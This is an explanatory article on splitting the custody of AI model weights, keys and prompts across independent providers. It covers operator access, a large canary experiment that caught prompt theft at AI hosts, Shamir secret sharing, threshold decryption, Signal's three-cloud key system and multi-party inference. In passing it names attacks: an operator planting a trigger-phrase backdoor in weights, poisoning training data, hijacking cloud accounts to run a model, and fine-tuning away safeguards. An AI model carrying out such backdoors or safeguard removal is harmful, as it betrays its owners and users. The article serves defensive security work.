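# Splitting the custody and auditing of AI workloads among several providers

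## What operators can see, and what splitting is meant to change

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. Many organisations that train models, or use them to answer the public's questions, do so on machines in somebody else's data centre. The organisation that runs those machines, called the operator, can ordinarily read, copy or change whatever is on them. Splitting custody means that several independent organisations each hold only part of what is needed to steal a model, so none of them can steal it alone. Banks have long used the same principle for vaults that open only with two different keys, each held by a different officer.

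If the operator keeps the only record of what ran on a machine, it can rewrite that record, and an auditor who relies on it sees only what the operator chose to leave in. If a second organisation keeps its own copy, comparing the two reveals any rewriting.

All of this depends on the organisations being separate, meaning that they belong to different trust domains. A trust domain is everything that one administrator, owner or authority can control or order others to change. Two subsidiaries of one company are in the same trust domain, even if they have different names and offices.

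### What lies on the machines

To train a model, a developer runs a batch of examples through it, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and calculates a small correction to each weight from a list of numbers called the gradient. The machines apply these corrections and repeat the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. They periodically save the run's full state as a checkpoint so that a crash does not erase weeks of work.

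Serving is simpler. The model takes in a user's question, called the prompt, and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. The machine keeps intermediate results in working memory so that it doesn't have to repeat the arithmetic for each new word.

| What lies there | Why someone would want it | Who at the operator can normally reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It may include patient records, private code or licensed text | Storage administrators; anyone with full ("root") rights on the training machines |
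| Gradients | They carry traces of the examples behind them, sometimes enough to rebuild an example | Root administrators; network engineers, where traffic between machines runs unencrypted |
| Checkpoints | Each one is a complete model that a thief could restart | Storage and backup staff; anyone with a storage credential |
| Weights in use | They are the product itself | Root administrators; whoever controls the hypervisor |
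| Prompts and outputs | They contain source code, plans, passwords, confidences | Root administrators on the serving machines; staff of any company that passes them on in readable form |
| Working memory | It holds a numerical trace of the conversation, from which a skilled reader may recover text | Root administrators; whoever controls the hypervisor |
| Logs | They contain prompts and outputs again, except that these stay | Support, billing and abuse teams; anyone who can open the monitoring dashboard |

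The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three kinds of distrust. The model's owner cannot be sure that the operator's administrators will not take the weights. The data's owner cannot be sure that the operator or the model's owner is trustworthy. The operator cannot be sure that a customer's program will not attack the machine. NVIDIA sells hardware meant to solve these problems, so it has a reason to exaggerate them, but the description fits how ordinary servers work.

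People with no rights on the machine can get in with leaked credentials. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports a 2025 survey by the security firm Wiz, which found that 65% of the 50 AI companies it examined had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, the site where programmers store code. One company had left access tokens in a deleted copy of a project, and those tokens gave access to a thousand private models. A researcher quoted in 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* found thousands of machine-learning tools that anyone on the internet could reach without credentials, in some cases along with training datasets and the settings of the training runs.

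### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Operators encrypt files on disk (encryption at rest) so that a thief who steals the disk can't read them. They also encrypt messages crossing the network (encryption in transit). Neither method protects data while it is being processed.

A prompt is encrypted on its way from the user's laptop to the data centre, where the server's software has to decrypt it. The processor must multiply the numbers that represent the prompt's words, and multiplying encrypted numbers gives meaningless results. Some special cryptographic schemes avoid this problem, but they are much slower. The prompt and the answer stay in memory as plain text until the answer is encrypted and sent back. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that the host operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read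 them there.

The weights are more exposed than prompts. A prompt is unencrypted for seconds, whereas the server decrypts the weights when it loads them and keeps them decrypted for as long as the model is in service.

In September 2026, operators' ability to see customer data became a practical concern for some large customers. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in Anthropic's data retention policy. Separately, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its own model with part of a famous problem. Neither case involved a break-in. The customers had a promise about what the vendor would do with their data, and some of them now wanted an arrangement in which the vendor could not see the data.

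### Four harms

Looking is only one of the things that can go wrong, and a defence against it may do nothing about the others.

Reading means learning what a prompt, an output or a dataset contains. Copying matters most for weights. Reading a few pages of weights reveals little, but a person with the whole file can run the model anywhere, for as long as they like and without the owner's safeguards, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

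An attacker can alter a workload without learning or keeping anything. An operator could plant a hidden rule in the weights that makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in the input, or it could poison the training data. More simply, it could serve a smaller model than the customer pays for. Keeping the weights secret from outsiders does not show a customer whether the right weights produced an answer.

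Unauthorised use means running a model for a purpose its owner forbade, without ever holding the file that contains its weights. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a 2024 experiment in which the security firm Permiso deliberately left a key to its own Amazon cloud account on GitHub. Strangers were trying the key within minutes. About 40 days later they ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days, most of them for a sexual role-play service, and the model they abused most was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Tighter security around the weights would not have stopped them, because they stole no weights and ran the model through an account that was allowed to use it.

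An operator can also refuse to run a job or stop it halfway, and NVIDIA says its protected hardware does not prevent this. Splitting tends to make the problem worse, because the work then depends on more organisations taking part.

### Parties that look and parties that cheat

How much protection a split gives depends on how badly the organisations in it are prepared to behave. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows every step as agreed and sends only correct messages, but keeps everything it handles and tries to learn from it. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false numbers, changing the software or stopping partway through. Defences against semi-honest parties usually need far fewer resources, but some fail as soon as one party sends a wrong number.

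The cryptographic terms do not quite match ordinary moral judgments. Most people would say a host cheated if it promised to delete prompts and secretly kept them, in breach of its contract. A cryptographer may still call that host semi-honest, because it returned the right answers and no protocol can make a company erase what it has seen. The only sure technical way to prevent a host from keeping customers' prompts is never to let it have them in readable form.

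Most splitting schemes also rest on a non-collusion assumption. Some set of the parties could break the protection by combining what they hold, and the scheme assumes they will not.

If prevention fails, an owner may still be able to detect misuse. An NVIDIA post on protecting models distinguishes preventing an incident from detecting one, and proposes canaries for detection. A canary is bait with no legitimate use, so any sign of its use is an alarm. The post shows how to hide one in a model file saved in Pickle, a format that can run code when someone opens the file. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance for financial firms, similarly recommends putting unique markers in the prompts a firm sends to an outside model and watching for them elsewhere. Detection may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it helps much less with stolen weights, because the copy already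 exists by the time the alarm goes off.

### Two million baited prompts

The best public evidence that hosts leak comes from a very large canary experiment. HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit and is now chief research officer at the security company Dragos, ran it from July to November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), he reported breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers ignoring settings against data retention.

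His team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Every prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Each secret was in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt, as Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out. The team also worked out the paths that prompts took from nested error messages and requests for images. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* counts roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the researchers could not identify.

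The earliest of the three breaches dated back to mid-July, and none of the providers knew of it until Dragos told them. In the largest, Constantin reports, attackers took every request Dragos had sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys planted as bait. Within hours they tried some of the keys. They also looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users, and the planted keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The same machines were handling real customers' prompts, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

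Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging functions. Some US providers passed prompts on to Chinese AI organisations, and one of the planted links surfaced in a company's internal chat in China. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

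Much of this came to light through OpenRouter, a company that forwards customers' requests to a pool of hosts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and withdrawn the label "Zero Data Retention", a promise to store neither prompts nor answers, from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three providers, and other sources disagree about which they were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, relays a social media post that lists AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

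Together AI, Phala and Novita published their own notices, which are useful because they do not depend on Dragos, a company that sells security. According to ENTER.CO's summary of the notices, a coding agent at Together AI exposed a credential, which an outsider used to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Novita had a routing error that sent some customers' requests to another company's service from late May to 11 November. Phala, which specialises in protected hardware, had an intruder on a server. None of the three notices describes a host deliberately spying on its customers.

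The experiment does not show how often prompts are copied, because its two million baits were not a random sample of the industry's traffic. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly warns that it does not show every provider disclosing prompts. It must also undercount copying, since it catches only people who use what they take. Somebody who copied prompts for the source code in them and never used a key or a link would have left no trace. The AWS keys are stronger evidence than the links, because an automatic scanner may open a link for harmless reasons but is unlikely to add itself as a user of someone's cloud account. The experiment covered only the reading and copying of prompts, and did not test whether anyone steals weights or tampers with them.

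### More companies, or divided ones

A prompt on one of Moore's routes might pass through three or four independent companies. Each could hold the whole prompt, which is the opposite of splitting it.

A developer that rents from three clouds normally puts a full copy of the model's weights in each, to have enough chips and to stay online if one cloud fails. This replication protects against losing the model, but it also lets a thief steal the model from any of the three. To split the model, the developer would instead give each organisation a share, a piece that is useless until combined with enough others. Organisations that hold shares or keys for someone else are called custodians. Under a threshold rule, written t-of-n, any t of the n custodians can recover the secret and fewer cannot. With 3-of-5, a thief must compromise three custodians, and the owner can still recover the secret if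 two are lost.

Splitting a workload into pieces does not by itself create separate trust domains. Operators routinely spread a large model over many chips because it does not fit on one, but a single administrator can still access all of them.

Roles can be divided as well as secrets. One company can host the computation while another holds the decryption key. The chip maker can vouch for which software is running through a statement signed by the hardware. A relay can pass on encrypted requests so that the host never learns who sent them. A log keeper can hold the record of what ran, and an auditor from another organisation can compare that record with the published software. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, calls the privacy side of this division "partitioning". The aim, according to its draft on the subject, is for each party other than the user to have access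 to only one type of information about that user.

Companies often combine roles instead, because it is convenient. Microsoft (2026) analysed an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway program that many firms place between their own software and the AI services they buy. Such a gateway may hold the keys to all those services, its own master keys, its database passwords and the rules for what each customer may do. If a firm buys from five independent providers through one gateway, an attacker who compromises that machine can gain access to all five accounts. Keys are also the easiest thing on the list to divide, since a key is only a few dozen bytes long and is used only when someone has a file to unlock.

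## Splitting keys and stored weights between custodians

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published secret sharing, a method of dividing a key between custodians that avoids two faults of cutting it in half. When each custodian holds half the digits, a thief who steals one half has far less left to guess, and if either half is lost, so is the key.

### Secret sharing in small numbers

In Shamir's method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets a different point on that line. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can recover the secret together, but one alone cannot.

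The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing every result by 17 and keeping only the remainder, so 23 becomes 6. Suppose the secret is 5 and its owner wants a 2-of-3 rule. She picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, gets 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. She gives the first custodian f(1) = 8, the second f(2) = 11 and the third f(3) = 14, then deletes the line.

To recover the secret from the first two shares, she notes that the line rises by 11 − 8 between x = 1 and x = 2. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 8 − (11 − 8) = 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. The other pairs work too, with different multipliers; the second and third shares, for example, give 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5.

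The first custodian cannot learn anything about the secret from its share of 8 alone. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 8, and a secret of 16 would require a slope of 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Every secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the custodian has. If the scheme used ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, with no negative slopes, the custodian would know that the secret was at most 8.

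Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of 70 or 80 digits, because a secret with only 17 possible values is easy to guess. For a higher threshold, they replace the line with a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola for a 3-of-5 rule.

This works only if the custodians return the right numbers. If the second one returns 12, the owner computes 2 × 8 − 12 = 4 and has a useless key. She can detect the error by asking the third custodian, because the three points no longer lie on one line, but she can't tell which number is wrong. With three custodians, she can try the key computed from each pair of numbers on the encrypted file. Larger systems publish check values when they create the shares, so that anyone can test a share before using it.

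A patient thief might rob one custodian in March and another in October. The custodians can defeat this by refreshing their shares, which means adding the points of a second line that crosses the axis at 0. With 6x as the second line, the numbers come out like this:

| | First custodian | Second custodian | Third custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Added | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| New share | 14 | 6 | 15 |

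The new shares still give the secret, since 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. But a thief who combines the first custodian's old share, 8, with the second's new share, 6, gets 10. To get the secret, he must steal shares from two custodians between one refresh and the next. In practice, each custodian contributes a random line so that none of them knows the total. The custodians must also delete their old shares, including backups, and an outsider cannot confirm that they did. Refreshing does not help once someone has the secret itself, because the secret stays the same.

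### Why the custodians of a model hold a key

An owner could split the weights in this way, but each share would be as large as the full set of weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Five custodians would store a total of ten terabytes, and under a 3-of-5 rule the owner would have to fetch six terabytes each time the model starts. Encrypting the weights with a random 32-byte key and splitting only the key takes much less storage and data transfer. The owner can then keep the encrypted file on ordinary storage in any cloud, in as many copies as they like.

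The owner gives up some security this way, because Shamir's shares are safe against any amount of computing, whereas the encrypted file is only as safe as its cipher. A leaked key is more likely than a broken cipher. If the key leaks, the owner can encrypt the weights again under a new one, but a thief who already copied the old file can now open it, so an encrypted model is worth stealing even for someone who doesn't have the key yet.

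### Keys that nobody puts together

Anyone who gathers enough shares can reconstruct the whole key and then decrypt every file it protects without asking the custodians again. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each custodian use its share locally and send back only a partial result.

In the example, the secret is 5. Suppose each encrypted file comes with a public number c, and that c⁵ unlocks the file's own key. The first custodian returns c⁸ and the second returns c¹¹. The machine requesting the file squares the first number and divides by the second, which gives c to the power 2 × 8 − 11, or c⁵. This is the same calculation as before, done in the exponents (in a number system where exponents also wrap round at 17). At realistic sizes, nobody knows a practical way to recover 8 from c⁸. So the machine obtains c⁵, which opens this one file, but not the secret itself. The next file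 has a different c, so the machine has to make a new request. The custodians can count its requests, record them and refuse them. They can also create their shares jointly, each contributing a random line, so that the secret never exists in one place.

Signatures can be split in a similar way. Each custodian produces part of a digital signature, and the parts combine into one that anybody can check. This helps more against tampering than against theft. If a developer's servers load only weights with a valid signature, a single administrator cannot substitute altered weights unless they can also turn off the check. Designers of cryptocurrency wallets spread a key over several secure devices so that no single device ever holds all of it (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*).

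### Keys kept outside the cloud

A simpler arrangement, called external key management, uses one outside keyholder, either the customer or a third party, and does not split the key into shares. The owner encrypts the weights with a file key, then encrypts the file key with a master key that stays on the keyholder's equipment. When a machine in the cloud needs the weights, the cloud provider sends the encrypted file key to the keyholder. The keyholder checks who is asking and why, then decrypts the file key and returns it so the machine can decrypt the weights.

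Cloud providers also sell "customer-managed keys", which are weaker than external keys despite the similar name. The customer writes the rules about who may use a key, but the provider runs the equipment that stores the key and enforces the rules, so the key and the machine are in one trust domain. With an external key, someone who steals the provider's disks or an administrator who copies the stored file cannot read the data unless the keyholder answers a request.

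A valid password shows only that the requester has the password, so a careful keyholder will also want attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software is running, before it releases anything. A single keyholder is also a target, because the master key unlocks everything it protects. An owner worried about this can divide the master key among several outside custodians using the threshold methods above.

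### Rules that need several approvals

Some actions should need approval from more than one person. Exporting weights, which means copying them out of their usual data centre, is the clearest case. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, is another, because a few hours of it can remove a model's safeguards.

A company can program a server to require two approvals before it releases a file, but whoever administers the server can change that number to one. The rule is much stronger if the approvers hold shares of the decryption key, because then the file can't be exported unless enough of them take part. The approvers might be the developer's security chief, an outside custodian and an auditor. Each should sign a request that names the exact file, the destination and an expiry date, since a vague request could cover exports the approver didn't intend. Changes to the list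 of approvers should require the same approvals, or an attacker could change the list first and then approve the export.

Fine-tuning produces a new file of weights that is nearly identical to the old one. If the job saves that file without encrypting it under a divided key, those who approved the job have unknowingly approved an export.

People can't approve everything, though. A large service may restart machines hundreds of times a day, and an approver who gets that many requests will soon approve them all without checking. Routine starts need automatic custodians that apply fixed rules, so that people review only the rare and dangerous requests.

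### Signal's experiment with three clouds

The best-documented attempt to run a divided key system at scale protected the keys of Signal users rather than AI. Signal is a messaging app with tens of millions of users, and it cannot read their messages. A user who loses a phone also loses the key to whatever the phone had encrypted. The longer version of Connell and colleagues' paper lists the data Signal had in mind as account settings, contact lists and group memberships. Signal wanted users to be able to recover the key with a short PIN, but did not want to be able to recover it itself.

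A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the design depends on limiting guesses. Apple, Google and WhatsApp do this with secure hardware that counts attempts, but each relies on a single type of hardware, and one flaw could expose many users. Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) used three types, each in a different American company's cloud: Intel SGX in Microsoft's Azure, AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud and Nitro in Amazon's AWS. Each is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected area meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents.

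To back up or recover a key, the phone goes through these steps:

1. It proves that it belongs to the account, if necessary with a code sent by text message, and opens an encrypted connection to each cloud. It checks each enclave's attestation and hangs up if the software is not on its list.
2. It disguises the PIN with a random number and sends the disguised PIN to all three.
3. Each enclave combines what it received with a secret key it keeps for that user alone, returns the result and adds one to its count.
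4. The phone removes the disguise. It now has three numbers that depend on both the PIN and the enclaves' keys.
5. In a backup, the phone uses the three numbers to mask shares of the user's key. In a recovery, it uses them to unmask the shares and put the key together.

The enclaves never receive the PIN and cannot detect whether a guess was right, because a wrong PIN only produces wrong numbers on the phone. Each enclave deletes its key for that user after a fixed number of requests, whatever the outcome. If n enclaves each answer u requests and a recovery needs t of them, an attacker gets at most nu/t guesses, rounded down. Under Signal's 3-of-3 rule, that is u. Under a 2-of-3 rule with ten requests per enclave, it would be 15, because the attacker could spread guesses over different pairs.

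Connell and colleagues consider three attackers: a Signal employee who can start machines and change their software, a cloud company with physical access to its own hardware, and an outside hacker. None of them can recover a key by taking over only two of the three clouds. An attacker who takes over all three must still guess the PIN, but can make unlimited guesses and would soon find a four-digit PIN. The design does not protect someone whose phone is compromised, and it does not hide who is recovering a key or when.

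Signal's own employees are harder to guard against. Connell and colleagues considered spreading the system over separate organisations but decided against it, because reliable ones are hard to find and expensive. Signal therefore ran all three clusters itself. The safeguards against its staff were the hardware and the phone app, which connects only to software it recognises. Signal also writes the app, but the code is public, so outsiders can look for a weakened check. The system was still divided among clouds and chip designs more than among organisations, so it does not give a developer three independent custodians as protection from its own administrators.

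Much of the engineering went into protecting the counter. Someone who can restore a machine's old memory can set its count back from three to two and keep guessing indefinitely. SVR3 kept everything in enclave memory and wrote nothing to disk, so there was no old file to restore. But memory is lost when a machine fails, so each cloud ran seven copies, and five had to agree on every change. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three machines, so an attacker with physical access who rolls back two of them still leaves one with the true count.

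Updating the software was slow for a related reason. An enclave would pass data only to an enclave running identical code, because otherwise a dishonest administrator could have installed a leaky version and moved everyone's keys into it. So each phone had to transfer its own secret from the old version to the new one. A new release of the app takes about 90 days to reach everybody, and Signal had to run both versions of the enclave software until then.

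Storing a key took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering it took almost as long. About 70% of that time was spent waiting for the servers to respond and 30% checking attestations. Servers for a test system with room for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or $0.0025 per user a year. Connell and colleagues' conference slides give $0.0009 for the production system, which had room for 500 million. Both figures divide the bill by capacity, and Signal has far fewer than 500 million users, so the cost per actual user would have been several times higher, though still well under a dollar. Neither figure includes engineers' pay.

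It is harder to say how many people SVR3 ever protected. In July 2024 Connell and colleagues wrote that "a part of SVR3" had reached millions of users and that the full system was still to come. The part they describe as already in production is the method the copies use to agree on changes, which the previous system, SVR2, was using in a single trust domain. This is therefore not evidence that millions of keys were ever divided among three clouds. However, Signal's *Releases* page for libsignal, the code library inside its apps, lists support for production SVR3 enclaves in version 0.49.0, from about the same time.

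Signal later removed SVR3. *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (Pitrus, 2026) reproduces Signal's release notes for users of the openSUSE version of Linux. According to an entry from January 2025, Signal removed SVR3 from all the links between the library and the apps. An entry from April 2025 reads "Completely remove SVR3 support". SVR2 was still receiving new enclaves in February 2026. The notes include no reason for the removal. At these prices, server bills seem a less likely reason than the work of keeping three kinds of hardware patched and in sync, but that is a guess.

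Signal has since introduced optional message backups, which rely on the much older idea of making the user the only custodian of the key. The user's device generates a 64-character recovery key, and according to MacRumors' *Signal Private Messenger Rolls Out Secure Backups for iPhone* (2025), Signal cannot help anyone who loses it.

### When a custodian refuses or loses its share

Every custodian whose consent is necessary can also stop the work, by accident or on purpose. Suppose each custodian is unreachable 1% of the time, and that a thief has a 1% chance of robbing any one of them. If these events are independent, which is a generous assumption, the threshold rules compare as follows:

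| Rule | Chance that the owner cannot get the key | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1% | 1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

A 3-of-3 rule protects very well against theft but locks the owner out for about 260 hours a year, compared with under three hours for a 2-of-3 rule. Signal chose 3-of-3 knowingly, writing in the project's documentation, "We'll happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". It could accept this risk because most users still have a working phone with the key on it and can make a fresh backup, so only people who lost their phones at the wrong moment would be affected.

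If too many shares of the only key are lost, the owner loses access to a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Most owners would keep a spare key in a safe, which a thief would then target. A custodian can also go bankrupt, or withhold its share in a dispute over fees. An owner with a 3-of-5 rule can do without two such custodians and appoint new ones, but an owner with a 3-of-3 rule has to negotiate.

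Short outages are most disruptive after a power failure, when every machine restarts and needs the key at the same time. Operators will be tempted to keep a copy nearby to avoid waiting, and each copy reduces the custodians' control.

### The model is whole when it runs

In SVR3 the pieces of the key were combined on the user's own phone, where the key belonged, but the pieces of an AI model's key are combined on the operator's machine. The decrypted weights then sit in that machine's memory, as on any ordinary server, and an administrator needs to copy them only once. However many custodians there were, and wherever they were based, they would see one properly approved request and no sign of the copying.

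Threshold decryption does not change this. It keeps the master key away from the host, but the host still receives the key to the file it is about to load. If the custodians refuse the next request, they prevent the next start, but machines that are already running keep the weights in memory and continue to use them. A popular model may be loaded on thousands of machines at once, and its weights could be stolen from any of them.

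Divided keys protect copies that are not in use, such as backups, old checkpoints, retired models and files in transit between data centres. There are many of these copies, and people often forget about them. For a model in service, split storage controls which hosts receive the weights and when, but not what a host does with them afterwards. Controlling that requires either running the model without assembling it on any one operator's machines, or using hardware that prevents the operator from accessing its own computer's memory.

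## Running a model that no provider holds whole

Several providers can run a model together in two main ways without any of them holding all its weights. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the weights and the prompt stay split into shares throughout, and the providers do arithmetic on the shares. The other way is to divide the network into blocks of layers and have each provider run one block normally. MPC's secrecy is mathematically proven, but even a small language model takes many seconds to produce each word this way. A divided network runs at close to normal speed, but its only protection is the expense of rebuilding the missing blocks.

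### Adding and multiplying in shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without learning anything about each other's inputs beyond what the result reveals (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*).

Suppose providers A and B have to compute with x = 6, a number from a user's prompt, and y = 7, one of the model's weights. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, so 106 becomes 6 and −18 becomes 82. The user picks a random share for A and gives B the share that makes the two add up to 6. The model's owner splits 7 the same way.

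| | A's share | B's share | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| y | 40 | 67 | 7 |
| a | 59 | 43 | 2 |
| b | 12 | 91 | 3 |
| c = a × b | 70 | 36 | 6 |

Addition needs no communication between A and B. A adds its shares of x and y and gets 21, and B adds its own and gets 92. Together these make 113, which is 13 modulo 100.

Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums contains terms such as 81 × 67, for which A holds one number and B the other. The providers get round this with a triple, shown in the last three rows: two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Both providers received shares of the triple beforehand, and neither knows the numbers themselves. They proceed as follows:

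1. Each provider subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. A gets 22 and 28, and B gets 82 and 76.
2. They send each other these results and add them up. Both now know that x − a = 4 and y − b = 4.
3. A calculates 70 + 4 × 12 + 4 × 59 + 4 × 4 = 370 and keeps 70. B calculates 36 + 4 × 91 + 4 × 43 = 572 and keeps 72. Only one of them adds the 4 × 4.
4. These are shares of the product, since 70 + 72 = 142, which leaves 42.

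It works because xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b). With the unsplit values x = 6, y = 7, a = 2, b = 3 and c = 6, the right side is 6 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 42.

Knowing that x − a = 4 doesn't help A, because a could be anything from 0 to 99, so x could be too. But the providers can use each triple only once. If they masked a second number with the same a, subtracting one published result from the other would reveal the difference between the two secrets.

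A dealer can make the triples quickly, but it must be independent of both providers, because if it tells A that a = 2, A also learns that x = 6. The two providers can also make the triples themselves, using encryption that allows addition, but this is slower. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system called Otak, which placed one server at Microsoft's Azure and the other at Amazon's AWS. Otak produced some of the preparatory material in protected hardware from three manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's hardware would not reveal the material.

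The proof of secrecy covers only what one provider sees. If A and B combine their shares, they can recover the prompt and the weights. The proof also usually assumes that both providers follow the rules. As with shares of a key, one false number makes the result wrong. Some protocols include checks that detect this, but the checks add overhead and are rare in this field. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and related models privately. Of these, 55 assume semi-honest parties and four defend against malicious ones.

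### Why the easy steps become the slow ones

When an ordinary chip runs a language model, it spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. MPC handles this part fairly well, because the providers can mask a whole table at once and finish the multiplication with one exchange of messages.

The small steps in between cause the difficulty. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, which takes exponentials and a division. GELU is a curve that lets large positive numbers through and brings negative ones close to zero. LayerNorm divides by a square root to keep the numbers in a sensible range. A normal chip does all this quickly, but these steps take more than addition and multiplication, and the providers cannot see whether a number is large or small. In the example, one provider saw the 6 as 81 and the other saw it as 25. The providers have to approximate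 the curve with a long series of multiplications or take the hidden number apart bit by bit, and many of these steps cannot start until the previous one has finished.

Each exchange between the providers takes a round trip over the network. Suppose a model has 40 layers and each layer needs 100 exchanges in a row. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) then takes 4,000 round trips. If the providers are in distant cities and a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, they would spend 200 seconds per token waiting for messages.

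Garbled circuits avoid most of the waiting because messages flow in one direction, but they require sending far more data. One provider writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and encrypts it, and the other works through it without knowing what any bit means. According to Liu and colleagues, each AND gate, which combines two bits, takes 32 bytes. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers needs roughly a thousand of these gates, or about 32 kilobytes.

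Designers can also change the model to suit the method, for example by replacing softmax with a simpler function. Of the 62 systems reviewed by Das and colleagues, only seven compute the original model exactly. Another 40 approximate it and 14 alter its structure, so their answers may differ somewhat from those of the model the developer tested.

### Seconds, minutes and gigabytes per word

Running a model split among providers has become much more efficient since Otak. The systems Otak competed with sent more than six gigabytes between two clouds to classify a single image with a small network. In 2023 a system called PUMA ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, at about five minutes per token.

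Das and colleagues collected the published measurements for four leading designs and projected them to larger models. The table gives the time taken and the data sent for each token.

| System | Who computes | Measured, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 6.4 min, 188 GB |
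| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS | One server, on encrypted numbers | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Without protection, a 70-billion-weight model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. An answer of 200 tokens would take SIGMA more than six hours.

SIGMA's times also exclude preparation. Its dealer splits the non-linear functions in advance and gives each server a key for its half, which saves many round trips later. For a model with 70 billion weights, the keys come to about 1.4 terabytes, and sending them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the calculation itself. NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so it needs only one server. Its published time of 52 seconds is an average over 32 requests processed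 together, and a single request takes the 28 minutes shown in the table.

These figures are rough, and sources disagree even about the same system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee at about eight minutes per token, while Das and colleagues report nearly fourteen. PUMA's 164 seconds excludes prompt processing time. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one whose published results were directly comparable. The differences between rows therefore mean less than the gap between all of them and ordinary inference, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster.

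The gap in size between fully protected models and commercial ones isn't closing quickly. The largest model that anyone in the review ran under full protection is still SIGMA's, from 2024, with 13 billion weights, while commercial models have passed a trillion. *FuseFSS* (2026) still uses SIGMA as the baseline to improve on. Reports of larger models come with conditions. One system reached 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of the work, and another reached 16.4 billion with a model that uses about 2.8 billion for any one token. *Maverick* (2026) reports that a laptop can use a 400-billion-weight model at 7 to 15 tokens a second, but in this mode the user only checks the server's work and does not hide the prompt from it.

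In 43 of the 62 systems, the computation runs between a user and a server, and the usual aim is to hide the prompt from the server and the weights from the user. The server may hold the weights in readable form, which is fine if it belongs to the developer but doesn't protect them from a host the developer distrusts. To keep the weights from every host, the developer has to split the weights themselves into shares, as Otak does, and Das and colleagues note that this adds overhead to the large multiplications too.

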